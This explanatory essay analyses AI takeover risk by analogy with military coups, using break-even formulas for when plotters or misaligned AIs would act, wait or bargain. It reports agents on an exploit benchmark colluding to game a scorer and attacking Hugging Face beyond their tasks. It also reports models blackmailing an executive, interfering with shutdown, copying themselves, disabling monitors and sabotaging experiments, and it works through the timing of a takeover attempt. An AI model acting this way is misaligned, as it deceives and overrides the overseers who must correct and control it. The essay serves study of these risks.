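He expects that some group of AIs will eventually have a coordination advantage if development continues unabated, but he doesn't think this is inevitable. The AIs might lack a private way to communicate. People might also be able to rely on simpler tools that don't pursue goals, or on defences that are much easier to build than to break. A long-term correlation advantage should be easier to prevent than a short-term one, because people would have time to deal with each attempt before the next.

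Other AIs might join one that moves first to share in the gains. Carlsmith notes that this blurs the distinction between coordinated and uncoordinated takeovers, because the AIs could work together without communicating beforehand. Joining late also removes the secrecy problem, since only the first AI knows of the plot until the attempt begins and nobody else can report it.

The first mover has to guess whether others will follow. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of succeeding alone and an 80 percent chance if the others join, and it thinks they are as likely to join as not. Its overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.80, or about 43 percent. An AI that could judge the others' dispositions by examining its own could make that guess much more reliably than an officer could about his colleagues. The attempt itself would serve the same purpose as the radio broadcast Singh describes, and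 AIs that would never have started a takeover might join one they thought was succeeding.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 gave some evidence about how readily AI agents join one another. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that each require an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some found a way to leave messages for one another, and a large group went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

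OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Two, including the Cotra who devised the story of Alex, were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third was from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack, including more than 90 percent of the 533 who had been on the board for at least four hours when it began.

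About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. They organised themselves quickly. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents also developed rules for vetoing one another's plans, and some began signing their messages cryptographically after a case of mistaken identity.

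The agents' main motive was to pass the test. Those with impossible tasks wanted to trick the automated scorer, and they hoped to find information on Hugging Face's systems about how it worked. Of 100 agents who joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 21 mentioned helping their peers. An AI produced these counts, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully.

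The attack spread somewhat as coups do in Singh's account. About 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, and participation then rose rapidly to more than 90 percent. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. But the agents were not really playing a coordination game as officers do, because they had no reason to expect punishment for standing aside. The early success probably attracted them mainly because it made the attack look useful. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which may have encouraged them to join.

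Many agents took risks for the group that an officer would hesitate to take. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, just to give the others information. Several of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing. One reasoned that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero", so the sacrifice was rational. In terms of the break-even formula, it thought it had almost nothing to lose.

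The copies behaved differently. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another kept taking part but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another rejected the idea as manipulative, and the first agent obeyed. But ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

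If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 2 percent chance of reporting the attack, the chance that none would report it would have been about one in 1.4 million. Either the agents' decisions were strongly correlated or each agent's chance of reporting was much lower than 2 percent. Some agents thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it, so their silence did not necessarily come from loyalty to a conspiracy. Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on 13 July even though none had informed on the others, which shows that a plot can fail even if every member keeps quiet.

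Nothing in these findings suggests an attempted takeover. The agents broke the rules to get passing scores and, like the Nepalese police who mutinied over their rations, did not try to replace the people in charge. Their deception was aimed mostly at automatic checks, and signs that they tried to hide from humans were rare and weak. They did seek access and resources that would be useful for many purposes, and this is the behaviour that most resembles the start of a takeover.

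Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though copies of it had joined the attack, and could not rule out that it misled them. They studied events only up to 13 July, and OpenAI says agents broke further into its systems after that. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, so the share that joined this attack is a poor estimate of how many would join a takeover.

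## What happens to those who fail

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had little reason to fear punishment, but an officer who joins a coup risks his career and perhaps his life. In the break-even formula, F is the value of failure and includes everything that follows a defeat. F varies widely because rulers execute some failed plotters and pardon others. Nobody appears to have published a worldwide count of how many plotters rulers execute, jail, exile, dismiss or pardon.

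### What the datasets record

The main datasets don't record what happened to defeated plotters. The Cline Center records each coup's outcome, the kind of people who started it and the fate of the deposed leader. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identifies who led 474 coups between 1950 and 2020 and how senior they were. Researchers could use that list to compare the fates of generals and corporals, but they would first have to trace what happened to each leader.

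The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* describes a death count for each event that combines executed plotters, executed rulers and people killed during the coup. A figure of 40 could therefore mean 40 officers shot after a trial or 40 people killed in the fighting.

Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, come closest to measuring what happens to those who fail. They built a dataset that measures how severe the punishment was after each failed attempt. But a single measure for a whole attempt can't show how many plotters suffered each fate, or whether the leaders fared worse than their followers.

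Recent cases show how varied the outcomes are, but not how common each one is. This is because newspapers are much more likely to report mass death sentences, especially if some of the convicts are foreigners, than a government quietly retiring a major.

### From death sentences to pardons

In May 2024 Christian Malanga, a Congolese politician based in the United States, led armed men into an office of the presidency in Kinshasa. Security forces soon killed him. That September, TRT World reported that a military court had tried 51 people, sentenced 37 to death and acquitted 14.

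The 37 included three Americans, among them Malanga's son. Kasongo, Rolley and colleagues (2025), in *Congo commutes death sentences for US citizens in failed coup*, report that Congo's president reduced the Americans' sentences to life imprisonment the following April, just before a senior American adviser visited the country. Congo sent them to the United States the same month, and by February 2026 the FBI was gathering evidence for a federal trial in Utah, according to Benin Web TV's *Coup d'État manqué en RDC* (2026). A count of death sentences would therefore exaggerate how many plotters the state kills after a trial. A count of executions would leave out Malanga, who died before anybody could try him. (He had left the Congolese army in 2010, so his attack may not even meet Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup attempt.)

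Many suspects wait a long time for a verdict. Mali's military government began arresting soldiers over an alleged plot in August 2025 and eventually held several dozen, including two generals. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) reports that a year later the government had not tried them, though it had expelled several from the army by decree. The soldiers deny taking part in any coup attempt. A court sentenced a French intelligence agent to 20 years in the same affair, but the head of the junta later pardoned him, according to Axadle's *Mali Junta Pardons French Agent Jailed for 'Undermining the State'*. Support from a foreign government probably helped the convicts in both Congo and Mali, and few army officers have such support.

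Nigeria arrested a group of officers in autumn 2025 over an alleged plot against President Tinubu. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) says investigators identified an army colonel, Mohammed Ma'aji, as the plot's main organiser. He had twice failed to win promotion to brigadier general, and the authorities allegedly caught him by inviting him to a meeting about his promotion. At the end of September 2026, a court martial was still deciding whether to admit the accused officers' statements as evidence, according to Nigerian Eye's *Alleged Coup Trial* (2026).

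Six other defendants are on trial in a civilian court. *Court admits FG's evidence against six alleged coup plotters* (Nnochiri, 2026) describes two who had very minor roles even on the prosecution's account. One is a maintenance worker at the presidential villa, who told investigators that the colonel had offered him money to recruit 18 or 19 people working there. The other is a cleric, who said the plotters had recruited him to pray that their plan would not leak. The court has admitted the defendants' recorded statements as evidence, rejecting their claim that investigators obtained the statements by force. It has set further hearings for December.

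The charges in that case include failing to disclose intelligence. Under such a law, someone who refuses to join a plot may still face prison for keeping quiet about it. This gives him a reason to report the plotters, which makes recruitment riskier for them.

### Leaders and followers

South Korea punished the leader of a failed self-coup more severely than his followers, as one might expect. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to parliament, but they withdrew after parliament voted to lift the decree. Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026 and has appealed. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that a court sentenced five of his commanders to between 9 and 18 years in September 2026. Their sentences average just under 13 years, about half of what prosecutors had requested.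 The longest went to a commander who the court found had known the plan was illegal.

In Turkey, some of the most junior participants received life sentences. eNCA's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2026) describes the case of Alper Kalin, a trainee pilot at an air base that the plotters used in July 2016. His family says his superiors collected the cadets' phones and told them they were taking part in an anti-terrorism exercise. Officials say he was deeply involved in the plot. A court gave him and 12 others on his course life sentences in 2020, even though their commanding officers had testified that the cadets knew nothing. Turkey's highest appeals court upheld a stricter form of the sentence in 2023.

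If the family's account is right, the threat of prison could not have deterred Kalin, because he never decided to join a coup. Break-even calculations apply only to people who know what they are joining. In many coups, those people may be a small group of officers, while most of the soldiers are following orders.

### What a failed coup does to the regime

A failed coup also affects people who had nothing to do with it. Laure Bokobza and four colleagues studied more than 23,000 cabinet ministers in dictatorships between the late 1960s and 2016. They compared each country's cabinet turnover after a failed coup with its turnover in other years, allowing for worldwide changes over time. In JOP Blog's *The Morning After*, they report that dictators replaced an extra 8 to 11 percent of the cabinet in the year after a failed coup, or two to three extra ministers in a cabinet of 25.

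The dictators were most likely to remove defence ministers, foreign ministers and deputy leaders, particularly those who were new to the job or did not belong to the dictator's party. A loyal minister who had served for years in a minor post was no more likely than usual to lose it.

*Replication of The Morning After* (Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the original results from the same data and code, then tried other statistical methods. The effect lost statistical significance in two versions. One replaced actual coup attempts with an estimate of coup risk, which tests a slightly different claim. The other added measures of coup-proofing to a model that already included many variables. Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues judged the original findings robust overall.

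Dictators also purge their armies. Koga argues in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* that any coup, successful or not, makes it harder for powerful insiders to unite against the dictator for a while, and that he uses that time to remove officers he distrusts. Koga's data on 438 dictators between 1969 and 2003 support the argument.

Ordinary citizens may suffer as well. In *Deterring threats and settling scores*, Curtice and Arnon studied physical integrity rights, such as freedom from torture and political killing, between 1980 and 2015. Governments respected these rights less after both successful and failed coups, but the repression lasted longer after failed ones. Curtice and Arnon attribute the difference to governments lacking the information to know whom to target. Secrecy among plotters may therefore prolong the repression after a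 failed coup, because the ruler can't tell whether all of them have been caught.

Some researchers are more hopeful. *Opening Up, or Digging In?*, by Powell, Chacha and Smith, discusses the claim that even a failed coup roughly doubles the chance that an authoritarian regime will become democratic. The claim could be true even if most regimes become harsher after a failed coup. If the usual chance were 2 percent a year, doubling it to 4 percent would still leave 96 of every 100 regimes authoritarian a year later.

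An officer who cares about his country has to include these effects in F. He has another reason to hold back if he expects his failure to bring years of repression, but he might accept worse odds if he thinks a failed attempt could push the ruler into reform.

### Does severe punishment deter coups?

Easton and Siverson found that authoritarian leaders who carried out more severe purges after a failed coup tended to stay in power longer. Democratic leaders gained nothing from purges, and changes in military spending did not help leaders last longer.

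This is weaker evidence for deterrence than it may seem. A purge can protect a ruler by removing the people who would have led the next coup, even if it frightens nobody else. Rulers who are already secure may also be the ones who can risk a severe purge, in which case their security would explain both the purge and their long tenure. Other research links purges to a higher risk of coups.

*Tenure through Tyranny?*, which followed leaders in 69 African and Latin American states month by month from 1990 to 2006, offers some indirect support for deterrence. Leaders were more vulnerable to coups when they seemed to repress dissidents less harshly than is normal for the challenge they faced. Officers may have taken the restraint as a sign of weakness. But the study covers the treatment of dissidents, and officers might react differently to leniency towards failed plotters.

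A better test would compare countries by the punishment officers expect. If severe punishment deters plotters with poor chances, countries known for it should have fewer attempts, and a larger share of those attempts should succeed.

Severe punishment may deter officers from starting a coup, but it may also give those who have started one a reason to keep fighting. The colonel who values success at 100, failure at −100 and his career at 20 needs a 60 percent chance of success to begin. If the ruler increases the punishment for everyone involved, so that failure is worth −300, the colonel needs an 80 percent chance. But once the coup has begun, he can't return to his old career, and if surrender brings the same −300 as defeat, he loses nothing by fighting on, however poor his chances are.

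Suppose the ruler offers a lighter punishment, worth −50, to anyone who surrenders. The colonel should then fight on only if his chance of winning is above (−50 + 300) / (100 + 300), or about 63 percent. But the offer also makes starting a coup less frightening. If he is sure he could surrender in time, failure is worth −50 to him, and he will start one whenever his chance of winning is above 47 percent.

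| Punishment | Chance needed to start | Chance needed to fight on |
|---|---|---|
| −100 for everyone | 60% | any |
| −300 for everyone | 80% | any |
| −300, or −50 for those who surrender | 47% | 63% |

A ruler can avoid much of this trade-off by offering leniency only to followers. The leader still faces −300 if he fails, so he needs an 80 percent chance of success to begin. But he knows his soldiers can safely desert him, which lowers his chance. The offer works only if the soldiers hear it in time and believe it. Life sentences for cadets who went home the next morning would make soldiers less likely to believe the next offer.

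### What an AI loses by failing

Execution is a terrible outcome for almost any officer. Developers who caught an AI attempting a takeover could shut it down, delete it or retrain it, but the AI might not mind any of these things for their own sake. How much it loses by failing depends on what it wants and on what would have happened if it had obeyed.

Deletion is a serious loss for an AI that wants to keep running and could have run for years by obeying, but the AI loses only a month if its developers plan to retire it next month.

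Other AIs might care about results in the world instead, and mind being switched off only because they could no longer work towards them. Such an AI might prefer deletion to retraining, because retraining could turn its abilities against its goals, while deletion would only remove one system that shares them.

An AI might not mind deletion at all if it expects later systems to carry on its work. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100 and a successor that shares its goals at 50. If it obeys, it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its developers will overlook its misalignment and build such a successor, so S, the value of obeying, is 15. If it tries and fails, the developers will look much harder for the problem and the chance falls to 5 percent, so F, the value of failing, is 2.5. Its break-even probability of success is 12.5 / 97.5, or about 13 percent. Even if the developers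 would have replaced it anyway, failure leaves it worse off because its misalignment is less likely to go unnoticed.

If the developers are so thorough that the chance of such a successor is 5 percent whether or not they catch an attempt, an AI that tries and fails is no worse off than one that obeys. The break-even probability is then zero.

| The AI's situation | S | F | Break-even probability |
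|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to keep running, and obedience would let it | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| It wants to keep running, but will soon be obsolete | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| Successors may share its goals if nobody catches it | 15 | 2.5 | 13% |
| Developers will probably remove its goals either way | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0% |

The last row implies that the better developers become at removing misaligned goals from the next system, the less a misaligned AI loses by attempting a takeover now. Their work is still worthwhile because it makes the next system safer, but it makes the period before the replacement more dangerous if the AI has any real chance of success.

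There is also a limit to how far developers can lower F. A ruler can threaten an officer's family as well as his life, but for an AI that cares only about its influence over the future, the worst outcome is losing all of that influence. If deletion or retraining would already cause that, threatening something harsher would not lower F further.

How much an AI loses from a failed attempt also depends on what developers do with its other copies. It loses very little if they treat the copy that failed as a faulty machine and leave the rest running, but one failure is enough to end the AI if they shut down every copy. Punishing everyone at an air base for a coup attempt is unfair because cadets and colonels may know and want very different things. Shutting down every copy of an AI is easier to defend because the copies share the training that may have produced the attempt.

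### What a caught attempt would teach developers

A ruler who arrests a colonel learns a lot about that colonel but much less about the rest of the army, while a developer who catches one copy of an AI attempting a takeover has evidence about all the other copies. A ruler also can't replay a coup to find out what provoked it, but a developer can put other copies in the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time to see when the behaviour disappears.

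A single incident would still leave developers unsure whether their AI is misaligned, because a well-meaning AI might misread its instructions and do something that looks like an attempt to seize power. Suppose the developers think there is a 10 percent chance that their AI is misaligned. They also think there is a 20 percent chance that a misaligned AI would make an attempt and be caught, and a 1 percent chance that a harmless one would cause a similar-looking incident. After such an incident, the chance that the AI is misaligned rises to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.009), or 69 percent. If harmless AIs cause similar incidents 5 percent of the time, it rises only to 31 percent. Repeating the test can help distinguish a misunderstanding from a plan, unless the AI recognises the tests and behaves well in them.

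People who work on AI safety disagree about whether developers would act on evidence of a failed takeover attempt. Optimists argue that a real attempt would persuade people who doubt the theoretical arguments. Staff, customers and governments could examine what the AI did, and a company that kept using it would be responsible for whatever happened next. Catching an attempt could then lead to much stricter controls across the industry.

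The pessimistic argument is that a company would have strong reasons to explain away a failed attempt. By then the AI might be doing much of the company's research, and competitors would gain from any pause. The company could call the attempt a malfunction, train the AI not to repeat it and keep using it. This is roughly what Cotra expects of Magma, the company in her story about Alex.

A government can act on a suspected coup plot while denying that there was one, as Nigeria's did. Aleke's *Finally, Military Confirms Attempted Coup, Identifies 16 to Be Court-martialed* reports that the military first described its investigation of 16 officers as routine discipline, then confirmed the alleged coup attempt about three months later. It had detained the officers in the meantime. If a company denied that its AI had attempted a takeover, the denial would likewise be poor evidence that the company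 had not acted against the AI.

However, rulers have a stronger reason to act than companies do. A president who ignores a plot may be the first person the plotters kill. A company that withdraws its best AI bears the whole loss, while the danger of keeping it falls mostly on other people.

The company would also find it harder to respond selectively. Dictators who have just survived a coup keep most of their ministers, presumably because they need them to run the country, but they can remove the few they trust least. If copies of one AI do most of the company's work, it may have no copies it can trust more than the others. It would then have to restrict them all, replace them all or accept the risk.

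The AI's decision depends partly on how it expects the company to respond. If it expects a caught attempt to end in a few days of retraining that leaves its goals intact, F is almost as high as S, and trying can be worthwhile even at poor odds. If it expects the company to withdraw every copy and search its successors for the same goals, it has more to lose, provided that obedience would have left it with something worth keeping.

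## What loyalty is worth: purges, pay, promises and waiting

Punishment deters an insider only if it would leave him worse off than loyalty would, so a ruler must consider S, the value of staying loyal, as well as F. An officer's S can collapse within hours if he learns that the ruler plans to dismiss him. A misaligned AI may be in a similar position if its developers plan to replace or retrain it no matter how well it behaves.

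### Coups by officers who expect dismissal

The colonel from earlier sections values success at 100, failure at −100 and his career at 20, so he needs a 60 percent chance of success. Suppose he learns that the ruler is about to dismiss him and perhaps put him on trial, which lowers S from 20 to −50. His threshold falls to (−50 + 100) / (100 + 100), or 25 percent. He also has to hurry, because he will have almost no chance of success once he loses his troops. A coup attempt meant to prevent the plotter's own removal is called a pre-emptive coup.

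In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the head of the army, General Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) reports that the army refused to obey the new chief and within 17 hours had taken over the key state buildings and arrested Sharif. Idi Amin overthrew Uganda's president in 1971 after the president tried to undermine him. In Guinea-Bissau, the president dismissed the military chief of staff in 1998, and the chief of staff promptly rebelled.

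### When dictators dare to purge

Sudduth argues that dictators purge their armies when officers are temporarily too weak to respond. Many researchers have assumed that rulers purge when they most fear a coup, but that is also when a purge is most likely to provoke one. The victims usually know a purge is coming. Saddam Hussein, for example, typically announced the names of officers he suspected of disloyalty.

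The argument uses a two-period model. In the first period, the dictator chooses how hard to purge, and the officers either attempt a coup at once, with a chance of success p₁, or wait. Without a purge, their chance in the second period would be p₂. A purge of strength c reduces it to p₂ / (1 + c). The purge takes time to work, because dismissed officers keep their supporters for a while and their replacements need time to take control. The officers therefore attempt a coup immediately if p₁ is larger than p₂ / (1 + c).

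If the officers have a 20 percent chance now and would otherwise have 50 percent next year, the dictator can purge until next year's chance is also 20 percent. (This corresponds to a c of 1.5.) The officers will tolerate this because acting now would give them no better chance. If they have a 60 percent chance now and expect only 40 percent next year, they will attempt a coup at once, even if he dismisses nobody.

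To test this, Sudduth collected data on purges by 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. Leaders removed potential rivals from the military in 320 of about 3,200 leader-years. The main test compares dictators who took power in a coup with those who did not. A successful coup shows everyone that enough armed men support the new ruler, so an officer who dislikes him will expect few allies for a while.

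Dictators who had taken power in a coup were less likely than others to lose it in another coup during roughly their first three years. They were also more likely to carry out purges during about their first six years. Dictators who had come to power in other ways were least likely to purge at the start, when their risk of a coup was highest. The early safety of dictators who took power in a coup is compatible with the coup trap, the tendency of coups to repeat, because the trap shows up over a decade and the safety lasts only about three years.

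Sudduth excluded purges of people who had fought against the new ruler, so punishment of those opponents does not explain the results. The results were similar after also excluding purges of officers close to the previous government. Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, likewise found that dictators are more likely to purge "first-generation" elites, who have valuable connections and can negotiate from a position of strength. An officer who helps a ruler into power may therefore still be purged.

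Some officers do fight back in the early years. A few months after Gaafar Nimeiry seized power in Sudan in 1969, he dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major el Atta, organised a coup, but other officers refused to join and the regime executed him.

The data probably understate how dangerous purges are. A ruler who expects a purge to provoke a coup will leave his officers alone, so most of the purges on record are ones that rulers considered safe. China may be a recent example. Sudduth's *Double-Edged Swords* (2026) notes that the defence ministry announced in January 2026 that it was investigating the country's highest-ranking general, Zhang Youxia. By the model's logic, a leader who does this publicly is confident that the army cannot respond, whether or not he thinks it is loyal.

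### Does paying the army help?

A ruler can also raise S by giving officers more to lose. In Sudduth's data, dictators with larger military budgets were less likely to lose power in a coup, after allowing for national income, economic growth and the type of regime. This is only indirect evidence about pay, since military budgets also buy fuel and tanks. It covers only successful coups, so we can't tell from it whether money made officers less willing to try. Powell pointed out that money can also make an army more capable. In Easton and Siverson's data, changes in military spending after a failed coup did not help leaders last longer.

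How a ruler pays officers may matter as much as how much he pays. A bonus that the colonel has already received, and keeps whatever happens, adds the same amount to the value of success, failure and loyalty, so his threshold stays at 60 percent. The same money paid as a salary that stops if he rebels raises only S, the value of staying loyal. A salary worth 20 would raise his threshold to (40 + 100) / 200, or 70 percent. But a future salary is a promise, so it raises the threshold only if the colonel believes he will be paid.

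### Why officers may not believe a good offer

Suppose a country's resources are worth 100, and a coup would destroy 20, leaving the winner with 80 and the loser with nothing. The officers have a 60 percent chance of success this year but only 40 percent next year. A coup now would give them 48 on average and the dictator 32. Both sides would do better if the dictator kept his post and gave the officers 50 next year.

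Next year, though, a coup would be worth only 32 to the officers, and the dictator would have no reason to give them more than that. If they foresee this, they will attempt the coup now, even though it wastes a fifth of the country's wealth. He has a commitment problem, meaning the officers can't believe his promise because he will later gain by breaking it. He could offer some of the money immediately, but Sudduth cites earlier research finding that bargaining still fails when power shifts far and fast enough.

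*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, 2010) applies this reasoning to new democracies. A dictatorship may build a large army to repress its people, and a democracy that inherits the army has less use for it. The new government may promise to leave the army alone, but the officers expect it to cut their numbers and privileges once it is secure, so they have a reason to overthrow it while they can. They have more reason to believe the promise if the government will still need the army, for example because of a hostile neighbour.

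A company that makes promises to an AI may have an even worse commitment problem than a government that makes promises to its officers. A retired officer still has some friends in the army who might act if the government broke its word, but an AI that has been replaced has no way to punish the company.

### How AI models have reacted to replacement

Researchers have tested what AI models do when they learn that people plan to shut them down. The best-known tests are the agentic misalignment experiments that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in June 2025. Agentic misalignment means that an AI agent pursues its own aims against the wishes of the people it works for. According to Cheng Siong Chin's *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), researchers gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. In one test,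 the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day.

Several models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96 percent of the time. Telling models not to blackmail anyone or leak information reduced the behaviour without eliminating it.

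Under the formula, a model in this position loses little by trying, because it will be shut down even if it obeys. But the model was also given a goal and a secret it could use for blackmail, so we can't tell from the blackmail rate alone how much the threat contributed.

Chin also describes experiments in which Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Models resisted more when Palisade told them they would never run again, which is what the formula predicts if permanent shutdown lowers S.

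Apollo Research, another testing organisation, gave OpenAI's o1 model a strong goal and let it discover that its developers would soon replace it. In about 2 percent of tests, o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement. In about 5 percent, it tried to disable a system that monitored it, but this fell below 1 percent when the researchers removed the instructions urging it to pursue its goal. So the assigned goal, as well as the prospect of replacement, affected o1's behaviour.

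Even where the behaviour fits the formula, the models may not have been weighing gains and losses as an officer would. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) considered several explanations for the blackmail and concluded that it came largely from a gap in safety training. That training had consisted mostly of conversations, with no examples of a model using tools to act by itself. In the test, Claude seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction.

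They found some support for this. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about admirable AIs, cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The executive in the scenario still intended to shut the model down, so this training worked without making obedience more rewarding. The training may have strengthened what Carlsmith calls inhibition, or changed the role the model was playing.

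Kutasov and colleagues tried the most obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas produced the same improvement.

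They warn against training a model on situations that closely resemble the test, because this can hide misalignment by improving the model's score without improving its behavior much elsewhere. Anthropic says that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. According to Kutasov and colleagues, no other released Claude model was trained on these scenarios, so the later models' perfect scores are more reassuring.

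Critics object that the original experiments were artificial. The researchers had deliberately removed the less harmful ways for a model to reach its goal, and they reported no blackmail of this kind in real use. A model might also treat an implausible story as a game. But Claude blackmailed more often when its written reasoning treated the situation as real than when it suspected a test. That is worrying if the model behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched, though the stories that seemed real may also have differed in other ways.

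In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in more recent models from several developers. In about half of 20 runs of one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it had objected to. Ten of the other eleven models never sabotaged it secretly, although many interfered openly. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce misbehaviour, partly by trying them on Gemini 3.1 Pro itself, so the rates are a poor guide to which model is most dangerous or how often any of them would do this in ordinary work.

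Lynch and colleagues also mention a real incident in which a software maintainer rejected an AI agent's contribution. The agent then published an attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. As far as their account shows, nobody was about to replace the agent, so an AI can try to coerce someone even when its existence isn't threatened.

The experiments show that some models, in some settings, will break rules to avoid a shutdown, which is one part of the argument for a pre-emptive takeover. But none of these models was trying to take over, and blackmailing one executive is closer to an officer resisting his own dismissal than to a coup. The experiments provide little evidence about whether a model would risk a much larger attempt, or how good a chance of success it would need.

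### When is it worth waiting?

An AI that expects replacement might act before it happens, or it might stay quiet and hope that its goals survive. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of taking over now and would have a 90 percent chance later. It gets nothing from a failed attempt or from obedience, and it also gets nothing if retraining removes its goals in the meantime. If q is the probability that its goals survive until the better opportunity, waiting gives it an overall chance of 0.9q. It should wait only if

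0.9q > 0.3,

which means that q must be above one third.

The officers in Sudduth's model make the same comparison. They tolerate a purge as long as a coup would be at least as likely to succeed later as it is now. If the chance of success is 30 percent now and would be 90 percent later without a purge, they would tolerate a purge that cut the later chance to 30 percent. For the AI, the equivalent of a purge is retraining.

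More realistically, its chances might improve a little with each new generation of models, while each generation brings another risk that its goals will disappear. The next table assumes that the chance of success rises by 15 percentage points per generation:

| Generations waited | Chance of success if goals survive | Overall chance, 90% survival per generation | Overall chance, 80% survival | Overall chance, 60% survival |
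|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 45% | 41% | 36% | 27% |
| 2 | 60% | 49% | 38% | 22% |
| 3 | 75% | 55% | 38% | 16% |
| 4 | 90% | 59% | 37% | 12% |

If the AI's goals have a 90 percent chance of surviving from one model to the next, it does best by waiting four generations. At 80 percent it should wait two or three, and at 60 percent it should act immediately. Developers who are good at changing goals between models may therefore face an earlier attempt, but one that succeeds 30 percent of the time instead of 59 percent. They would have less time to prepare, though a failed attempt would give them a warning they would not otherwise have had.

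How likely an AI's goals are to survive depends on its successors, since the system itself will soon be obsolete. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Stastny and co-authors (2025), considers three ways in which a successor might end up serving an earlier AI's goals. ("Schemers" here are misaligned AIs that act strategically against their developers.)

The successor might happen to have the same goals as the earlier AI. Redwood Research thinks this is unlikely if many different goals are compatible with good performance in training, and developers could make it less likely by changing the training data. Shared goals are almost impossible if the AI cares about itself rather than about the state of the world. A successor with different goals might still reward the earlier AI for having helped it, but the two cannot agree on terms because the successor doesn't exist yet.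 The AI could also secretly shape the successor's training, but it would then have to control a model's goals, which its own developers had failed to do, and it would have less feedback than they did.

If all three are unlikely, q is low. An AI with a fair chance of taking over would then have a reason to try soon. An AI with almost no chance would have little to gain from either trying or waiting, which might make it willing to bargain.

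### How much would an AI need?

*Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026) proposes that companies pay AIs for their work and let them spend the money as they like, after some vetting. A misaligned AI that rebelled and failed would lose all its future payments. The pay would raise S, as a salary does for an officer.

The difficulty is how much people would have to offer. An AI that is risk-neutral in resources values twice as many resources exactly twice as much. If such an AI has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails, an attempt is worth half the universe to it, so people would have to offer more than half to dissuade it. Even if they were willing, handing over that much might put the AI in a good position to seize the rest, and it would probably not believe such an enormous promise.

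Forethought therefore recommends training AIs to be risk-averse, meaning that they value each further unit of resources less than the one before. The illustration uses an AI that values w dollars of wealth at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This AI values having nothing at 0, $100 at about 0.63 and $394 at about 0.98. It values having the entire universe at almost exactly 1, so a few hundred dollars is worth nearly as much to it as the universe.

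Give this AI the same 50 percent chance of a takeover. An attempt is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.5. Now people offer it x dollars to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51 percent chance that they will pay. Cooperation is worth more than rebellion when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

Dividing by 0.51 and rearranging gives e^(−0.01x) < 1/51, so x must exceed 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Forethought's figure is $394. This amount is the total value of all future payments, and it equals about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts the future at 10 percent a year.

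More generally, if the AI has a chance p of taking over and a confidence t that people will pay, it accepts any amount above −100 × ln(1 − p/t). The formula has no solution unless t is greater than p:

| AI's chance of taking over | Its confidence in payment | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | $69 |
| 50% | 90% | $81 |
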